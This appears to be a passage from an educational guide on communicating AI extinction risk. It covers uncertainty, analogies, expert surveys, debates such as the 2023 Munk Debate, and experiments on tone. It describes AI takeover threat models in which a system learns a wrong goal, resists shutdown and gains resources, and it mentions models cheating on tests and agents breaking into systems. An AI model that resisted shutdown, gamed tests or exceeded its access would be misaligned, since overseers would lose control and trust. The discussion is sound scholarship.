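Many speakers leave out uncertainty because they expect it to reduce the audience's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, participants read a figure about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a statement that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it stood alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the statement.

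The other experiments showed broadly the same pattern. Across all four, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and barely lowered trust in the people who produced it. Words like "estimated" and "around" did not lower trust, but readers who saw them did not think the number any less certain. The researchers then tried a range, "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", in a live BBC News article about the unemployment rate and surveyed 1,531 readers. Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure about as much as the other readers did.

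All of these numbers described the present or the past, and forecasts may be different. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people shown a range for future COVID-19 deaths had less trust in scientists than people shown a single number. People also differ in how they react to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research on environmental health risks in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of the opposite. A speaker on AI risk should still give the range, because giving a single number would imply knowledge that nobody has, but she should expect a few listeners to trust her less.

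A writer who gives a range has to explain what kind of range it is. The range around an unemployment figure comes from the size of a survey, but "between 1% and 50%" for human extinction could mean that one person is very unsure, or that two people are each quite sure and disagree. An estimate of this kind needs to include who made it, what event it refers to and what period it covers. Without Evan Hubinger's name, his estimate of more than 10% becomes a claim about what scientists in general believe, and without its ten-year period it could refer to any time in the future.

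A speaker can leave out other qualifications. When she quotes METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she doesn't need to name the test suite, and if time is short, she can say "the measurement is very rough" instead of giving the range. But she has to mention the 50% failure rate, because without it listeners would think the model can be left to work alone all day.

### Familiar comparisons

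Comparisons save time because the audience already knows one half of them. They mislead when listeners carry over more than the speaker intended.

The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment made famous by Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. The story shows that a system could kill everyone without hating anyone, but it also suggests that the disaster happens because a machine takes an instruction too literally. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that a system brilliant enough to take over the world would hardly be stupid enough to misunderstand an instruction. The usual reply is that a system could understand what people meant and still not act on it, just as a tax adviser can understand the purpose of a law and still exploit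 a loophole in it. This answers Pinker's objection to the argument, but he is right about the story as most people tell it.

Another common comparison is with people who build a road over an ants' nest without hating ants. Like Vinge's remarks about animals, it makes indifference easy to picture. But it assumes that the gap in ability already exists and that the weaker side can do nothing about it. Ants had no part in creating humans, whereas people design and test AI systems and can influence whether they are built. Someone in the audience is also likely to object that ants have done well alongside us and vastly outnumber us.

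Advocates use evolution to explain unintended goals. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, yet it produced people who invented contraception. This is a real case of a selection process producing minds with their own aims, but the comparison wrongly implies that developers, like natural selection, have no intentions and cannot inspect their results. Dog breeding is closer in this respect because breeders know what they want. They have produced animals that are mostly fond of people, but also pugs that struggle to breathe. Mentioning both evolution and dog breeding makes it harder for a speaker to steer the audience towards one conclusion.

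One of the alarming articles that Hou and colleagues used warned that AI may soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". The comparison conveys how large the danger is and that a mistake in one country could kill people in another. It also suggests that someone would have to launch AI for it to do harm, that deterrence might work, and that experts understand how AI works.

Sceptics like to call a language model a "stochastic parrot", comparing it to a bird that repeats human speech without understanding it. The comparison is a good reminder that fluent answers don't prove understanding, but it understates what language models can do, such as helping to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years.

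Each comparison can be repaired by adding the main respect in which it fails:

| Comparison | A repaired version |
|---|---|
| Paperclips | "Developers trained a system to raise a factory's output. What it learned was to raise the reading on the meter, and it was capable enough to stop anyone from correcting it." |
| Ants | "Imagine that the ants were designing the road builders, and could still decide how to do it or whether to do it at all." |
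| Evolution | "Evolution selected us for having children, and we invented contraception. Developers have far more control than evolution had, but they also select by results." |
| Nuclear weapons | "As with nuclear weapons, one country's mistake could kill people everywhere. Unlike a bomb, an AI system might do it without an order." |
| Parrot | "A chatbot learned from human writing, and sounding sensible doesn't prove that it understands. But it can solve some problems that nobody had solved before." |

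### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Many chapters open with a parable, which Yudkowsky and Soares hope will convey a point more simply than an argument would. This approach makes sense because most of their readers have never thought about how a mind could differ from a human one.

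In one parable, birdlike aliens care deeply about having the correct number of stones in a nest, and think it obvious that any intelligent creature would too. Readers can see that the aliens have mistaken an accident of their own history for a universal truth, and may then wonder whether they have made the same mistake. But the parable also suggests that an AI system's values would be as unrelated to ours as the aliens' are, even though present systems learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. The book answers that a system can learn to predict what people write without coming to want what those people want. A teacher who uses the parable should explain both points to the class, because the story contains neither.

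The book also uses food as an example. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat because energy kept them alive. Their descendants used that taste to invent ice cream, and then sweeteners with no energy. An observer of early humans probably wouldn't have predicted either. In a critical review, the philosopher William MacAskill thought the book relied too heavily on evolution, because developers, unlike evolution, are trying to get a particular result and can test a system in many situations and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this helps less than it seems to, because engineers grow these systems instead of designing them and can't read a system's goals from the billions of numbers inside it. The food example shows that selection can miss its target, but experiments are needed to find out how often it will miss when developers are watching.

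*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a superintelligence could win by means nobody foresees by asking readers to imagine Aztecs watching a Spanish ship arrive, with no idea that guns exist. People can lose to a weapon they have never imagined, but smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Spaniards win. The comparison also makes the claim very hard to test, since a speaker can answer every practical objection by saying that the machine would think of something. It works better alongside one concrete route to disaster, which the speaker should call an example. The book also gives such a route, in a long fictional account of an AI called Sable.

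A parable's author also decides who turns out to be right. A reader with a good objection may find that a foolish alien is the one who raises it. One remedy is to have students rewrite the story so that the other side wins, then discuss which facts about AI would make their version the better one.

### *AI 2027* and the trouble with dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario told mostly month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research, has superhuman AI programmers by March 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one the AI systems exterminate humanity in 2030, and in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

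Listeners can picture a company running 200,000 copies of an AI programmer in March 2027, and they can ask who is checking the copies' work, whereas "AI research may speed up" gives them nothing to picture. Dates also let people find out if a story was wrong, which few warnings about AI allow.

Detail can mislead because it makes a story feel more likely while making it less likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that they had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and then break off relations with the United States. They asked another group how likely a break in relations was for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break is only one of the ways a break could happen. As with the five claims of the argument, each added detail lowers the chance that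 the whole scenario is right. The Alberta lecture videos had a similar problem, since two of the moments that drew the most viewers were predictions that failed.

Many readers took *AI 2027* as a prediction for 2027, partly because the authors put the year in the title and called the scenario their "best guess". But they also gave somewhat later median dates, by which they thought the event was 50% likely to have happened. Kokotajlo's was 2028. The two statements are consistent. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to each of the following years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Very few readers will work this out unless someone explains it to them.

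Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since changed their dates more than once. By November 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate was around 2030, and the following month the group published a new model that put full automation of programming several years later than its earlier model had. In spring 2026 they moved their dates earlier again. Revising dates as evidence arrives is part of a forecaster's job, but to someone who heard "2027" as a prophecy, the move to later dates sounds like an excuse and the move back sounds like panic.

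A speaker who uses the scenario now, with 2027 about to begin, should either show the authors' later dates beside the original ones or number the months from one instead of giving calendar dates. The argument that each step makes the next one easier doesn't depend on the year the scenario starts.

### How a message loses its qualification

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied how people make sense of AI, using 57 interviews with AI professionals and more than a million newspaper articles and social media posts. They warn that people simplify a complicated message as they pass it on. For example, someone who wants to slow AI down may say that superintelligence is coming, so we need to regulate the industry strictly. People may repeat only that superintelligence is coming, which excites investors and speeds AI up.

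Their best-known example is Sam Altman, who described Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing down, as critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues offer this as a plausible mechanism and did not measure how often it happens, but it is easy to guard against. The sentence about regulation puts the warning second, where people can easily leave it out. The warning is harder to remove from "Building superintelligence without strict rules would be reckless." Even if people shortened that to "building superintelligence would be reckless," it would not attract many investors.

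The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more likely than most slogans to keep its condition when people repeat it, because the sentence isn't worth repeating without the "if". But it omits that the book's claim is about superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". Someone who knows only the title will think Yudkowsky and Soares consider a safe superintelligence impossible, which they don't.

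### One paragraph at three levels

The following paragraph states the fourth and fifth claims of the argument in the language that specialists use:

Training selects for AI systems that score well on a proxy for what their developers want, in a limited range of situations. Systems that behave identically in those situations may behave differently in others, so a high score does not show which objective a system will pursue once it is deployed. Avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources are useful for achieving a wide range of objectives. Nobody knows whether current methods reliably prevent a highly capable system from acquiring an unintended objective and acting in these ways.

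A version for an adult with a few minutes to spare might read:

> Developers adjust an AI system until it scores well on many examples, using the score as a stand-in for what they actually want. Two systems with different goals can earn the same score and then behave differently in a new situation, so the score doesn't show which goal a system has. Whatever its goal, a very capable system would be more likely to achieve it by staying switched on and gaining money or computing power. Nobody knows whether today's training reliably prevents a system from trying to do so.

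This leaves out the technical terms a reader would need to look the subject up. It also contains a subtle mistake. "Whatever its goal" is stronger than "for a wide range of objectives", and it rules out a system whose goal includes letting people switch it off, which many researchers hope to build. "With most goals" is just as simple and allows for such a system.

For a relative at dinner, the explanation has to be shorter:

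> We train AI by scoring its results, and a system can get good results while learning the wrong goal. If it were capable enough, it might then resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it's off. Nobody knows for certain how to prevent this.

The simplified version leaves out the new situation, which was the reason testing might not reveal the problem, so the relative may reasonably ask why the developers don't just test the system more carefully. It also leaves out money and computing power, so he may picture a machine that only tries to stop people from unplugging it.

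The last version is a single sentence:

> A very capable AI might learn the wrong goal and resist being switched off.

The shortened version gives no reasons, so a listener who repeats it can't defend it or explain how it differs from a film plot. It is acceptable as the opening or headline of a longer explanation. Shortening it further to "AI will resist being switched off" removes any mention of the AI's capability and wrong goal, along with the word "might", and leaves a claim that the original paragraph does not support.

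### Tests for an acceptable simplification

A speaker can try these tests on a draft in about a quarter of an hour, preferably with somebody who doesn't know the subject.

1. Cut the sentence down to its main clause. If what remains is false, move the qualification into that clause.
2. Show the draft to an advocate and a sceptic. They needn't agree with the conclusion, but both should accept it as a fair statement of the claim.
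3. Ask the listener something the draft doesn't answer directly, such as whether keeping AI away from criminals would solve the problem. If she says yes, the draft has lost the difference between misuse and loss of control.
4. Say aloud the most important way in which each comparison fails. If the point disappears along with the comparison, it needs a different comparison.
5. Check that every probability comes with a name, an event and a period.
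6. Imagine that the listener learns next week what the draft left out. If she would simply know more, the omission is fine. If she would have to change her mind, put it back.

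## Presenting sceptics and advocates fairly

Two sides are too few for a discussion of extinction from AI, because people on the same side can hold conflicting views. In June 2023 the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued together, before an audience in Toronto, that AI does not threaten human existence. LeCun thought that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves and keep them under control, while Mitchell thought that nobody would build such machines in the foreseeable future. An audience that hears both of them called sceptics can't tell which reason it is accepting, and Mitchell's reason would no longer apply if LeCun were right that people will build such machines.

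### A map of positions

Two questions separate most of the people in this dispute: whether they expect superintelligence within the next few decades, and whether they think AI seriously endangers humanity. The table gives examples of each combination of views, with dates because people change their minds.

| | Thinks the danger is serious | Thinks the danger is small |
|---|---|---|
| Expects superintelligence within decades | Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark (2023) | Yann LeCun (2023), Ray Kurzweil |
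| Doesn't expect it that soon | Stuart Russell (2019) | Melanie Mitchell (2023) |

Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, believed that superintelligence was a long way off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. He and Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argue that nobody can show that superhuman AI is far away or that it would be safe, and that with everyone's life at stake, even a modest chance of disaster justifies a great deal of preparation. The best reply is that being unable to rule out a disaster does not establish how likely it is. Tegmark put the chance above 10%. LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark took to be one in a hundred million. Uncertainty is consistent with both numbers, so an advocate still has to give reasons for the higher one.

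LeCun's main argument, which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, is that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and has nothing to do with intelligence. He says engineers can leave that urge out of AI and make AI safe by improving it step by step. Advocates answer that a system could resist being switched off without any urge to dominate. LeCun's argument also depends on every developer being careful. He says good people will have better AI than bad people, but that helps only if somebody knows how to build a powerful system that stays obedient.

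Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, can point to the history of her field. Researchers in the 1960s thought human-level machines were close, and they were badly wrong. This is good evidence that people predict AI poorly, but it also counts against confident predictions that human-level machines will not arrive. Her case has also become outdated faster than LeCun's, because AI systems have since done things that many sceptics in 2023 did not expect. To present it fairly, a teacher should ask someone who still holds the view to restate it for current systems.

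Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, is the person most often missing from a panel. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he guessed that superhuman AI might take eighty years, but he still thought the danger serious. He asked whether we would put off thinking about an asteroid if astronomers found it was due to hit the Earth in 2069. A critic can reply that astronomers would know what was coming and where it would hit, whereas safety research done decades early may suit machines that nobody ends up building. But Russell's position shows that saying superhuman AI is a long way off doesn't answer the concern that it's dangerous.

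Two other groups don't fit on the map, because they mainly ask why anyone is talking about extinction. One thinks that such talk serves AI companies. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction so that regulators would burden their competitors. Talk of danger also makes a product sound powerful. Advocates reply that Bengio runs no AI company, that Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began warning people, and that a self-interested claim can be true. Sceptics can have commercial interests too, as LeCun worked for Meta in 2023.

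The other group thinks that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper made this case in March 2023, in reply to an open letter that asked for a pause in AI development. They are surely right that attention is limited and that the people already suffering harm seldom get much of it. Those who worry about extinction reply that the risk could still be real, and that if it is, it deserves attention as well. Experiments have not so far found that extinction stories make people care less about present harms.

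The title of *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) is therefore good advice for anyone planning a panel. But a panel of six people with five minutes each would be hard to follow, and there may be a better way to divide the subject. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists had told the podcaster Lex Fridman about existential risk, jobs and relationships. It found that they disagreed mostly about cause and effect and about what will happen, and much less about morals. The podcast's choice of guests may partly explain this, since the complaint about neglected harms is largely a moral one. But the finding seems right for the four positions in the table, as Bengio and LeCun, for example, both want people to survive.

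### What the experts think

The usual source on expert opinion is a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, with 2,778 respondents. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

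The median and mean differ because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers said 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%. A speaker can make the profession look fairly calm by quoting only the median, or very alarmed by quoting only the mean, so she should give both and explain the difference.

The question also has no deadline, and it combines extinction with disempowerment. Another version asked other researchers about a narrower event, a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice that for the wider question, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one. These answers are probably rough impressions. They also date from 2023, when researchers' other forecasts were changing quickly. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people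 was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated why experts give such different estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that we could always turn it off, and that others were overstating the danger. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

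The overall answers didn't divide as neatly as the clusters. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a danger that deserves attention, but a debate between two camps leaves out anyone who holds both.

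Field also asked how well people knew AI safety terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate the risk. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who were already worried may also have learned the term because they had more reason to read about AI safety. The sample included fewer than a dozen safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship that supported the survey.

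His own experiment gives the idea little support. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random: Russell on the difficulty of alignment, the technologist Bill Joy's warning about new technologies in general, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Readers found Russell the most convincing. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the final part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, though it does suggest that five minutes of reading won't change a sceptical engineer's mind.

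Surveys like these show that fear of extinction is not a fringe view among people who build AI. They also show that an advocate would be wrong to claim that experts agree the risk is high, because the median estimate is 5% and more than two-fifths of Field's sample thought that people overstate the danger. But surveys cannot establish how likely extinction is. Building AI doesn't make someone an expert at forecasting its effects, just as designing cars doesn't make an engineer an expert on how many people will die on the roads in 2080, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

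It's also unclear which way the samples are biased. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, which would raise the figures. But as Kestin and Soares point out, people who feared the work might not have chosen it as a career, which would lower them.

### False balance

Journalists learned about false balance mainly from climate change. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view, but someone who read only these newspapers could well have thought the scientists were divided.

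Telling the audience how many experts are on each side may not solve the problem. In a 2016 study by the psychologist Derek Koehler, all participants saw a complete count of how a panel of experts had divided on several issues, some with strong agreement and some without. Participants who also read comments from one expert on each side saw less agreement among the experts overall, and distinguished less clearly between the settled issues and the disputed ones. An audience that watches two people argue for an hour will probably remember them better than any survey result.

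Experts are divided on whether AI might cause human extinction, so a speaker who left out the sceptics "to avoid false balance" would be inventing a consensus. Climate scientists could also base their agreement on measurements of something already happening, while the researchers in the 2023 survey were guessing about something that hasn't happened.

The evidence in some parts of the AI dispute is lopsided. For example, models have cheated on tests in ways their developers did not want, and a guest who denies this should not get equal time with one who describes it. But two guests could fairly debate whether the cheating reveals a lasting goal.

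Second, a panel can mislead by including only extreme views. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A panel of just these two would have nobody near the median. A listener who averaged their estimates would get about 50%, ten times the median researcher's answer. Giving them equal time is fair to both guests, but it is unfair to the audience unless someone says where most researchers stand.

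### What happens when a speaker includes the other side

Including objections can also make a speaker more persuasive, depending on the audience and how she handles them. In 1945 Carl Hovland and other psychologists working for the United States Army played soldiers radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would last at least two years after Germany's defeat. One version gave only reasons to expect a long war, and the other also mentioned reasons to expect a short one. The two-sided talk worked better on men who had disagreed and on those who had finished high school, but less well than the one-sided talk on men who already agreed and on those with less schooling.

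Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis later found that the effect of a two-sided talk also holds up better against opposing arguments. Their listeners heard either a one-sided or a two-sided argument that the Soviet Union would be unable to make many atomic bombs for years, and some heard an opposing talk a week later. Of these, nearly all who had heard the one-sided version abandoned their new opinion, while most who had heard both sides kept it.

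In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many such studies. Messages that raised and answered objections were somewhat more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, raising objections without answering them made messages somewhat less persuasive than one-sided ones.

These findings are about persuasion, and the army's talk shows why we shouldn't read too much into them. Japan surrendered a little over three months after Germany did, so the two-sided version had moved its more educated listeners further towards a false belief, because it seemed fair. Answering every objection helps a campaigner persuade, but a teacher who wants calibrated judgement has to admit that nobody has answered some of them, and should expect to convince fewer people as a result. The Alberta course claimed to balance advocacy with scepticism, and students should judge any such claim by whether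 the sceptic ever wins a point.

### The Munk Debate

The best-known public debate on the subject took place on 22 June 2023 in a sold-out hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", with Bengio and Tegmark arguing for it and LeCun and Mitchell against. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, then all four talked freely for about 40 minutes before making closing statements.

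Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, first reported that support had fallen to 61%. The organisers later published a tally of 64% for and 36% against, which replaces his figure.

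Sources differ on the size of the shift. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives three points, and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the week after, gives four. Rounding could explain the difference. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the published percentages would be 67 and 64, but the fall would be 3.8 points, which rounds to four. Three is the better figure to quote because the organisers' results page gives it and it agrees with their published percentages.

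The three-point shift is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied to the email, and differences between those who replied and those who didn't could alone have produced the shift. The figures also don't show how many people changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had done so, but three points is the *net* change. The totals would be the same if 20% had moved towards the sceptics and 17% towards the advocates.

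The sceptics won because, under the rules, the winner is whichever side gains votes, but nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. They also had more people to win over, since two-thirds of the audience sided with the advocates at the start.

Von Wendt, an advocate who admits to being heavily biased, had expected his side to win easily. He speculates that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look moderate and reasonable, and that familiar rules of thumb, such as "people have always been afraid of technology", are easier to take in than arguments about goals. One of his readers who watched the same debate thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points.

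Although he was a careful listener, he also attached a probability to the wrong event. In his summary of the speakers' positions, he first gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote to correct him, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

Much of the debate went wrong in similar ways because the four speakers were answering different questions. LeCun said that AI was no existential threat because developers would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio said that developers would solve it only if they first admitted the threat. These claims barely conflict. Similarly, someone in Amsterdam may say that the sea is no danger to the city while the engineer who maintains the dykes calls it the greatest danger there is, even though both know the same facts.

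The motion also had no date, so it would be true even if the catastrophe came in 2150, yet the speakers spent much of their time on when superhuman AI would come and whether language models would lead to it. They also argued about policy, such as whether companies should publish their models openly. On priorities, Mitchell said that talk of extinction distracts from real harms, but someone could agree with her about that and still vote for the motion.

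### Eight weeks of argument

The Munk speakers had less than two hours, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, gave a different group eight weeks in April and May 2023. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which involved eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and two were specialists.

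The sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, so the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants said that any change in their forecasts was not due to the project's arguments.

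Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The two groups differed over how long AI would then take to far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

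The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and wanted ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even that was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations would shift their views. A teacher could ask a sceptical guest whether the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 count as such a demonstration.

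The two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Some of their apparent disagreement about whether things would go badly was about how soon they would.

The project had only 22 people, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. They also held their discussions before most of the evidence in this field existed. Still, if 22 well-informed people could not agree after eight weeks, a teacher should not judge her class by whether it agrees after ninety minutes. The participants did find out where they disagreed, and a class can do that too.

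### Other formats

A moderator can question a single advocate. At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin of the physics department questioned him for about 35 and the audience for another 13. Kestin and Soares call the conversation two-sided because Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. This format leaves time to discuss one objection fully, which rarely happens in a debate. But no convinced sceptic was there to reject a weak answer, and Soares usually got the last word. Attendees' estimates of the risk rose on average, as one would expect after an hour with an advocate.

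Paired readings let each side finish its argument without interruption. Before the Munk Debate, its moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded separate interviews with all four speakers. The Hub (2023) published them, and the interviews with LeCun and Bengio would make a good pair. Half the class could read LeCun first and the other half Bengio, so that the order favours neither.

Students can also argue a side themselves, but they may talk themselves into believing it. Peter Schwardmann and colleagues studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign the sides at random, and found that debaters came to believe more strongly in whichever side they had to argue. Students should therefore argue both sides before saying what they think, and they should not all start with the same side.

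Six days after the Munk Debate, another Toronto group held an "undebate" on whether AI would transform the economy or was overhyped. Now Playing Toronto's *OUR FIRST PUBLIC UNDEBATE* (2023) reports that the organisers chose this format because they saw debate as a competition that often makes people more polarised. The Munk vote doesn't show people becoming more polarised or learning much. A debate is still the easiest of these formats to fill a hall with, which matters for a public meeting.

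### A 90-minute session by premise

If the advocate and the sceptic each speak for 30 minutes on topics they choose themselves, they may never discuss the same thing. An organiser can instead split the argument into premises, ask both guests in advance how likely they think each one is, and spend the session on the premises they disagree about most.

Suppose the teacher sends two guests the following four premises, and asks them to assume in each case that the earlier ones are true.

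| Premise | Advocate | Sceptic | Advocate's figure ÷ sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2100, AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically important mental work | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 2. Some such system has a dangerous goal that nobody intended | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 3. People fail to notice or correct it in time | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| 4. It then prevails over everyone who opposes it | 50% | 10% | 5 |

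Multiplying the probabilities in each guest's column gives a 13.5% chance of disaster by this route for the advocate and 0.36% for the sceptic. The advocate's figure is 37.5 times the sceptic's, which is the product of the ratios in the last column (2.5 × 3 × 5). The guests agree on the first premise and disagree most on the fourth, so the fourth gets the most time.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
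| 0–15 | The teacher defines the terms and gives the 2023 survey's median and mean. Everyone writes down a probability for each premise, anonymously. |
| 15–20 | Premise 1. The guests say briefly why they agree, and mention someone who doesn't. |
| 20–35 | Premise 2. Does cheating on tests show that a model has a lasting goal, or only that its training had a fault? |
| 35–50 | Premise 3. What would people see first, and who would have the power to act on it? |
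| 50–75 | Premise 4. What would the system need, and who could take it away? The guests discuss one concrete case for ten minutes before moving to the general question. |
| 75–90 | Everyone answers again and writes down one reason for any change, or for having made none. The class then discusses whether extinction is the right thing to be talking about. |

The guests speak for equal time within each block, and the sceptic goes first on premises 2 and 4. Before replying, each guest has to restate the other's last point to the other's satisfaction. This takes a few minutes, but it would have helped the speakers in the Munk debate.

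The premises need careful wording. If the first one said "far better than people at everything", the two guests might not agree on it the way the forecasters did. The timetable should also depend on the sceptic. Someone with Mitchell's views might give premise 1 a 5% chance and then, supposing it true, give much the same answers as the advocate. Most of that session's hour should go to whether the machines will be built.

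The teacher keeps the complaints about company interests and neglected harms for the last 15 minutes because they don't bear on any of the four premises. If someone raises them during premise 2, she can write them on the board, but she has to come back to them with at least eight minutes left. Otherwise, the people who raised them will reasonably conclude that she wrote them down only to avoid discussing them.

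## Choosing tone, theme and medium for a mass audience

A 90-minute session on four premises might reach a hundred people. Everyone else will meet the subject in a headline or a video, and its creator can't ask them afterwards what they understood. The creator has to decide in advance how frightening to be, whether to talk about extinction or a risk closer to everyday life, and where to publish. Researchers have run experiments on tone and theme, but most of the figures on medium come from the people who made the videos and films.

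### How frightening to be

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested the effect of tone by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk or to join a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

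The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the fearful article chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

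Johanna also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the government regulates medicines. All three groups of readers supported this more than the control group did, with no significant differences among the three. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but chance could explain the difference. An automatically generated summary posted below her results nevertheless presented this as evidence that hope creates more support for regulation. Her analysis suggests that people wanted regulation more if they felt afraid, and also if they thought it would work, which readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think.

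The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, and readers who felt hopeful were less supportive. Both the fearful and the hopeful article slightly strengthened readers' intentions to read more about the risks and talk about them.

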